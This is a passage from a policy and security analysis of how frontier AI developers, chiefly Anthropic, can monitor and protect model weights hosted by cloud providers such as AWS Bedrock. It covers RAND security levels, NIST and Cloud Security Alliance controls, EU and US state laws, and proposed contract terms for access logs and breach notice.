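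Habryka doubted that Anthropic could see the cameras or tamper-proof entry records for the rooms where its models run. Even if it could, he argued, it had little way to confirm that the cameras covered every machine or that the servers were where the provider said they were. The provider also writes most of the logs that Anthropic reads, and on Bedrock it shares almost none of its logs with Anthropic.

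One participant objected that physical closeness isn't the same as access, and cited AWS's claims for its Nitro servers and NCC Group's review of them. Habryka replied that determined people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. NCC's review did not cover physical security, so it doesn't settle the question.

People are probably the best way to detect a theft. One ordered by an executive would need technicians, engineers and someone to run the model afterwards, and any of them might talk. That risk grows with the size of the team, regardless of logging. It's reasonable to think this makes an organised theft unlikely, but it gives Anthropic no way to find out at the time.

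If a provider sent the developer a copy of each access record as its systems wrote it, an executive who ordered a theft would also have to block the copy. That would involve more people and leave a gap in the developer's records. Clinton didn't say whether any partner sends such copies.

### The policy since 2026

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections but warns that the specifics may change.

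Anthropic moved the details of who is in scope to a new kind of document, the Risk Report. In the February 2026 report, it still covers corporate espionage and excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it still defines by their access to systems that process weights. Three months after the dispute, the wording Karnofsky had hoped to see clarified was almost unchanged.

Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders has changed. In May 2025 it wrote that the threats at this level didn't warrant protection against them. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

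The February report also lists ten notable controls on weights, most of which are hard to apply to a model service that a partner runs. For example, only devices that Anthropic manages may log in to systems containing weights, and technical restrictions prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. But Anthropic's staff can't enter the Bedrock accounts that hold Claude. Either the perimeter includes AWS's accounts, under controls that AWS operates, or the list describes only the systems Anthropic runs.

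The same report lists Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both under ASL-3, on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service. It also lists versions of Claude for national security work in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Anthropic wrote that it didn't monitor how people used those versions. That statement is about prompts, not weight theft, but it shows how little Anthropic can observe there.

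For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's fourth security level, SL4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Once AI can automate AI research, it recommends controls on malicious employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting either standard unilaterally. A cloud engineer is not obviously an employee or contractor of the developer, so the 2025 question of whether these promises cover cloud staff could come up again.

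Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google, a cloud company that builds its own models, joined such a regime, a developer following the recommendation could stop defending its weights against Google. Without such a regime, the developer would still have to consider Google a possible thief.

Anthropic also plans to collect and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, partly to catch insiders. The plan concerns its internal work, so it would cover a partner's host logs only if the partner supplied them. The officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and that review would be the natural point to ask for those logs.

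The public may not learn the result, because Anthropic says it can redact Risk Reports to protect details about organisations it works with. In some cases outside reviewers will read nearly complete versions and comment on the redactions, so they could judge the arrangements with partners without revealing them. The next Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog rud.is, AI's growing hacking ability was the main cause of changes throughout the report, including its appendix on weight security.

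Anthropic's clearest public requirement for its hosts is more general and appears in its summary of its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026. Companies that store, process or host Anthropic's data or infrastructure must sign extra security terms, maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications.

### What other companies promise

Other frontier developers publish similar policies. In 2025 these were OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The companies revise these documents often.

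| Company | What it promised for its own weights in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security controls that depend on how dangerous it rates the model's capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Controls matched to RAND's security levels, rising with capability |
| Microsoft | For high-risk models, protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats |
| Amazon | For models past a critical threshold, safeguards against inappropriate access |
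| Meta | For models of critical risk, protection against hacking and copying as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor" |

These promises are harder to break than Anthropic's because most of them are vaguer. xAI's phrase would cover a cloud company's engineer as easily as a criminal. Microsoft included insiders, whom Anthropic partly excludes. Who counts as an insider also matters less for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, since they can run their own models on their own clouds, where their own staff have access to the hosts. OpenAI depends on several outside providers, so it faces the same question as Anthropic.

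The cloud companies give their customers promises about staff access, so those promises help a developer that rents servers more clearly than one that supplies a model to a service like Bedrock. AWS says it meets Anthropic's security requirements for running Claude in customers' own buildings, but it hasn't published those requirements.

Habryka wrote about three cloud companies, each of which also develops models. Anthropic has since agreed to rent capacity from a fourth, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and has no other large cloud business to protect. If Anthropic's weights run there, a direct competitor operates the data center. Anthropic's audit and certification terms should apply to SpaceXAI as they do to Amazon, but auditors check periodically whether controls exist and wouldn't normally be watching when someone copied the weights.

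## Standards, laws and contracts that assign monitoring duties

A developer's security policy binds only the developer, so it can't make a cloud provider keep a log, read it or report what it finds. Security standards describe such duties and laws can impose them, but most so far give duties to one organisation at a time. Developers and cloud providers therefore have to divide the duties between them in contracts that the public can't read.

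### RAND's five levels

RAND defined the security levels SL1 to SL5 in its 2024 report on protecting model weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and recommended defences for each level.

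| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

A developer has to apply the scale to each copy of its weights, since a thief needs only the least protected one.

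RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out the third level in detail, with 262 controls, or specific security requirements, against 31 highly feasible methods of attack. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

SL3 covers insiders, and a host's engineers are insiders at the host, so a copy of the weights on rented machines would probably reach SL3 only if both the developer and the host applied the controls. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, most of which NIST wrote for an organisation protecting its own systems.

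### Who reviews the log of a weight store

AU-6, a control in NIST's catalogue, requires an organisation to review its audit records at a frequency it chooses, look for signs of unusual activity that it defines, and report findings to people it names. The organisation must also adjust the reviews when the risk changes, for example after information from law enforcement. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, reproduces the control's text in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*.

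A developer that rents storage can fill in the blanks to suit its weights. It might check the log every hour for reads by anything other than its serving machines, and alert the engineer on call if it finds any.

In a provider-run model service, the provider chooses how often to review the log and who receives the findings, because the log belongs to its system. It could review the log once a month and report only to its own security team. That could satisfy AU-6, and an auditor could confirm it, even if the developer never received a finding. If the police warned the developer that a gang was trying to steal its weights, the developer would have to ask the provider to review the log more often.

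| Arrangement | Who reviews reads of the weight file | Who reviews access beneath the storage service | What the developer learns without a special contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and servers that the developer rents | Developer | Provider | Its own findings, plus any staff-access entries the provider offers customers |
| Provider-run model service | Provider | Provider | Perhaps nothing |
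| Dedicated site where the developer runs everything | Developer | Developer | Everything except the landlord's records |
| Model service in a partner-run region | Local partner | Local partner | Perhaps nothing |
| Provider's equipment in a customer's building | Provider | Provider, with the customer holding door records | Perhaps nothing |

The table follows from who operates each system, since the companies don't publish their review duties.

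Even when the cloud provider and the developer both review their logs as AU-6 requires, they can miss a theft. For example, a storage engineer's tool might copy two terabytes at three in the morning under a maintenance ticket. The provider's reviewer sees the ticket and looks no further. The developer would know that it had reported no fault, but it can't see the log entry.

FedRAMP refers to a different control, SA-9, for the responsibilities of outside system owners, and notes that an agreement between the organisations would typically set these out. The standard therefore generally leaves a monitoring gap between two companies to be settled in their contract.

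### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect against attackers who may have 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers, released this first draft in March. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

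Systems that need direct access to the weights would sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated network in one building. Only software that the organisation had tested and signed could run there. The enclave would be part of a larger network with no outside connections. Hardware would cap the rate at which data could leave the enclave, and transfers too large for the cap would have to go on encrypted physical media.

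The cap is meant to hold "even if attempts go undetected", so it doesn't depend on anybody reading a log. Thiergart and colleagues leave the number open. By the earlier formula, t = W / r, making a theft of two terabytes take a year requires

r = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits / 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 0.5 megabits per second

That could carry a research team's summaries and results, but a public service that sends 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day needs about 180 times as much. The draft also forbids external connections. Bedrock couldn't meet the draft's requirements while selling access to the public. The draft's main use case is a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and uses its most valuable model internally. The nearest SL5 design for serving answers to outsiders is RAND's plan for restricted inference centres.

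The personnel rules require two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that hold the weights. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter alone. Everyone else, including vendors' staff, needs an escort who logs everything they do. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian with the top clearance. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider's technician would therefore need that clearance or an escort to replace a cable in these areas.

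Thiergart and colleagues write these rules for "the organization" but don't say which company that is when a developer rents the building. The draft lets the organisation's chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility. At a rented site, the developer and the provider could each have someone in one of those roles. The task force lists self-certification among its open questions because it isn't sure a private company's approval of its own building gives real assurance.

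The draft contains few rules about logs. It requires a record of visitors and continuous attestation with tamper-evident logging for accelerators, and it suggests monitoring how much of the bandwidth cap has been used. It is a partial overlay on NIST's catalogue and omits the whole family of audit controls, including AU-6. The complete version will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers cloud systems for classified information.

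It does include controls on suppliers, and three of them affect how two companies divide their duties. Contracts must identify who is responsible for security, prime contractors must pass their security terms down to subcontractors, and the organisation must review its suppliers regularly. The second control would help with a chain like the one planned for OpenAI's models in Germany, where SAP, Delos and Microsoft may each hold part of the record. But it covers only the terms in the first contract, so if OpenAI's contract with SAP didn't mention access records, the control wouldn't require SAP to include them in its contract with Delos.

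### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has gone furthest in dividing duties among companies. Its *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), released in June 2026, has 247 controls in 18 domains, including 13 controls on model security. The matrix assigns each control an owner from five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer.

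The "model provider" is the developer. The "orchestrated service provider" is the role closest to the operator of a service like Bedrock. On Bedrock, AWS would hold that role and also be the cloud service provider.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* tells auditors to look for documents that separate custody of data, which is the cloud company's responsibility, from ownership, which is the customer's. This division fits a developer that rents storage, but it fits Bedrock badly because a supplier owns the weights there and the customers own only their prompts and outputs.

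Under the same guidelines, auditors should check that infrastructure logs can track and report activity involving highly sensitive data. Weights should fall into that category if the provider has classified them correctly. The check doesn't cover who receives the reports, so a provider could again send them only to its own staff.

The matrix also contains everything in the alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, including LOG-10, a control on protecting audit records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that maps security controls to known attack methods, interprets LOG-10 as requiring both the cloud provider and the customer to protect their logs independently, with strict access controls, encryption and isolated storage. A thief would have to alter both sets of logs to hide the theft. This helps less when the weights are in a provider-run service, because the developer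 may have no logs of its own.

Audits follow the same boundaries. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment, at least once a year, of the components, processes and data each company is responsible for. One auditor could approve the developer's logging up to the delivery of a model, and another could approve the provider's logging from its arrival, without either having to check that anyone compares the two sets of logs.

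A yearly assessment could also come too late, because a theft could erase most of the developer's lead within four months. It can confirm that a working log exists, but the monitoring has to happen between audits.

Companies can answer the matrix's 320 assessment questions themselves and publish the result in the alliance's registry, or have a third party audit them. Both are voluntary. A developer choosing a host could ask for the answers on log access and model security before signing a contract.

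When an AI system causes harm or fails an audit, the model provider blames the configuration and the cloud provider blames its tenant, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026). The paper introduces the coalition's framework for sharing responsibility.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* divides monitoring duties more concretely for confidential models run on someone else's machines. The model provider controls which events its software reports, and must keep secrets out of debugging records. The platform's operator controls whether anyone collects those events. NVIDIA thinks operators need signals about health, capacity, failures and attestation, but never the weights, keys or prompts. Withholding the weights keeps them from leaking through the log. But because the duties are split, either company can leave a gap in the record, the model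 provider by not reporting an event or the operator by not collecting it.

### What the laws reach

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give adequate cybersecurity protection to each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act calls these developers "providers", not to be confused with cloud providers. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives the details in its security chapter.

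Signatories must protect a model until they publish its weights for download or securely delete them. This covers models still in training and models sold through Bedrock. The chapter's measures include a register of every device and location where the weights are stored. A developer would need information from AWS to register the copies in AWS's deployment accounts. The code allows other measures that achieve the same aim, so a developer might argue that AWS's assurances are enough.

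The code also requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware of a serious security breach, including theft of the weights. It doesn't require the cloud company to tell the developer about a breach. If AWS took a month to tell the developer, the five days would start after that month.

The Act leaves the choice of controls open. In Bregkou's comparison, 85 of the matrix's 247 controls, about a third, have no counterpart in the Act, which Bregkou attributes to the Act's focus on duties such as transparency and human oversight.

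California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This duty has no exception for weights on a cloud company's machines, but a developer can meet it with a general description and does not have to describe each host.

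The word "unreleased" could describe either the weights or the model. If it describes the weights, the duty covers Claude on Bedrock, because Anthropic has never published Claude's weights. If it describes the model, the duty ends when the model goes on sale, which is when more copies are made. The first reading seems better, because the law uses a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and its drafters could have written "undeployed" if they had meant the second.

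SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft from a data centre would probably go unreported until someone had used the model to hurt people.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so the same doubts about weights probably apply. Its deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred.

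Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Nee's article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, covered developers must adopt safeguards to protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This duty is more direct than California's because it concerns the safeguards themselves. Whether it covers weights already in service depends on the act's definitions.

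| Law | Weights on a cloud provider's machines | Models already on sale | Duty on the provider to tell the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Covered, as the developer's responsibility | Covered until the weights are public | None |
| California SB 53 | Covered, but only by the developer's published framework | Probably covered | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | None |
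| Illinois SB 315 | Probably covered, as the developer's responsibility | Unclear | Unclear |

Some of these laws also impose duties on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but for the models they develop, not the ones they host.

The reporting deadlines may also discourage a developer from looking for breaches. The EU's deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of a breach, and New York's from when it determines that an incident has occurred. A developer without access to the host's logs will reach either point later, if ever. One that receives the logs but doesn't read them may have to explain why it missed a theft. Lawyers might therefore advise against requesting the logs, although the security team would want them.

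### Stronger forms of oversight

A government could itself inspect the cloud providers that host model weights. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to sketch four ways of governing frontier AI.

The strictest option would need an act of Congress. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect sites, run its own penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and receive quarterly risk reports. It could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to provide the most security and burden the industry most. A second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers that sell to the federal government, and a third would have the industry certify itself. Under the last option, companies would cooperate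 with the government voluntarily.

These options are designed around developers. For weights on rented machines, the law would also have to explicitly give the institute's inspectors the right to enter the host's buildings and read its logs. The FedRAMP option might reach hosts more easily than its "medium" rating for security suggests, because the large cloud companies already go through FedRAMP and have auditors who know their systems. However, FedRAMP would cover only the services they submitted for approval, and the extra requirements would have to mention the developer's access to records.

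### Contract terms that could close the gaps

Without such a law, a developer can ask for monitoring as a condition of delivering its model. The basic term would give the developer a copy of the record made each time a weight file is read, including the type of system that made the request. The copy should go straight from the logging system to storage the developer controls, so that nobody at the provider has to decide whether to send it.

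NHIMG, a trade site about machine identity security, recommends that companies agree on minimum log fields, delivery deadlines and emergency contacts, and test them all before relying on them. It also advises settling in advance how long the provider keeps its logs and how it prevents tampering. Developers need these terms most for host logs, which they probably won't receive in full. Flaws can stay hidden for longer than providers usually keep logs, so a sensible minimum retention period would be the model's commercial life plus a year or two.

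Audit rights would let the developer, or an auditor both sides trust, examine what ordinary certifications leave out, such as whether the access records match the storage system's counts. Contracts with notice deadlines need to define which event determines when the deadline starts to run. If the provider has to report only confirmed theft, it can spend months confirming it. A deadline of 24 hours from the first serious suspicion would be more useful, though it would produce some false alarms.

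The two companies could also hold joint drills. A small team would copy a decoy weight file without warning anyone, and then measure how long each company's monitors took to notice and whether the developer received the record. Repeating the drill would give an estimate of d, the chance of detecting an attack of that kind. Twenty detections in twenty drills would be encouraging, but if d were only 0.86 that would still happen about once in twenty series, because

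0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Drills measure the attacks that the organisers thought of. They would reveal a broken log feed, which is probably the more common failure.

### Objections

Providers have a duty to protect their other customers, and host logs and camera footage from a shared data centre would contain information about them. A provider could reasonably refuse to hand these over and let an independent auditor look instead. Records of reads from the weight store don't raise this problem.

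Cost is a weak objection to logging every read from the weight store. If a service loads a two-terabyte model 2,000 times a day in 100-megabyte pieces, it generates 40 million log entries a day. At a kilobyte each, they take up 40 gigabytes a day, or less than 15 terabytes a year, which is about seven times the size of the model. Logging everything on every host would cost far more, as would hiring enough skilled people to read the logs.

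Secrecy is a stronger reason for providers to withhold this information. The number of loads would reveal roughly how many servers a provider devotes to one model, and details of its internal tools could help an attacker. A provider that competes with the developer has another reason to keep its operations private. Reporting only hourly totals for each region would hide some of this, but it would also hide a single extra read among thousands.

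Access logs can be a target for thieves because they show where the weights are, when servers load them and which systems can read them. Sending a copy of the logs to the developer adds a second place to steal them from, but a thief who wants to erase the evidence would then have to break into both companies. The second copy seems worth the risk if few people can read it and nobody can change it.

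The provider's lawyers may object most to early notice, because telling a developer about a suspicion could look like an admission of fault, and the developer might have to pass it on to a regulator. The contract could state that notice isn't an admission, and limit what the developer may do with the information before the facts are clear.

### What companies are known to use

Anthropic publishes general audit, certification and logging requirements for its hosts. Beyond these, neither Anthropic nor AWS has published a term that gives Anthropic a copy of the access records for its weights, sets a minimum retention period for those records or sets a deadline for reporting a suspected theft. Their private contracts may contain all three.

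Companies have not had time to fully adopt the newer standards. RAND estimates that a company that started on its SL3 controls on the day of publication, 25 August 2026, would finish between late February and late August 2027. The SL5 draft is still at version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues note that no current commercial accelerator has all the security features it requires.
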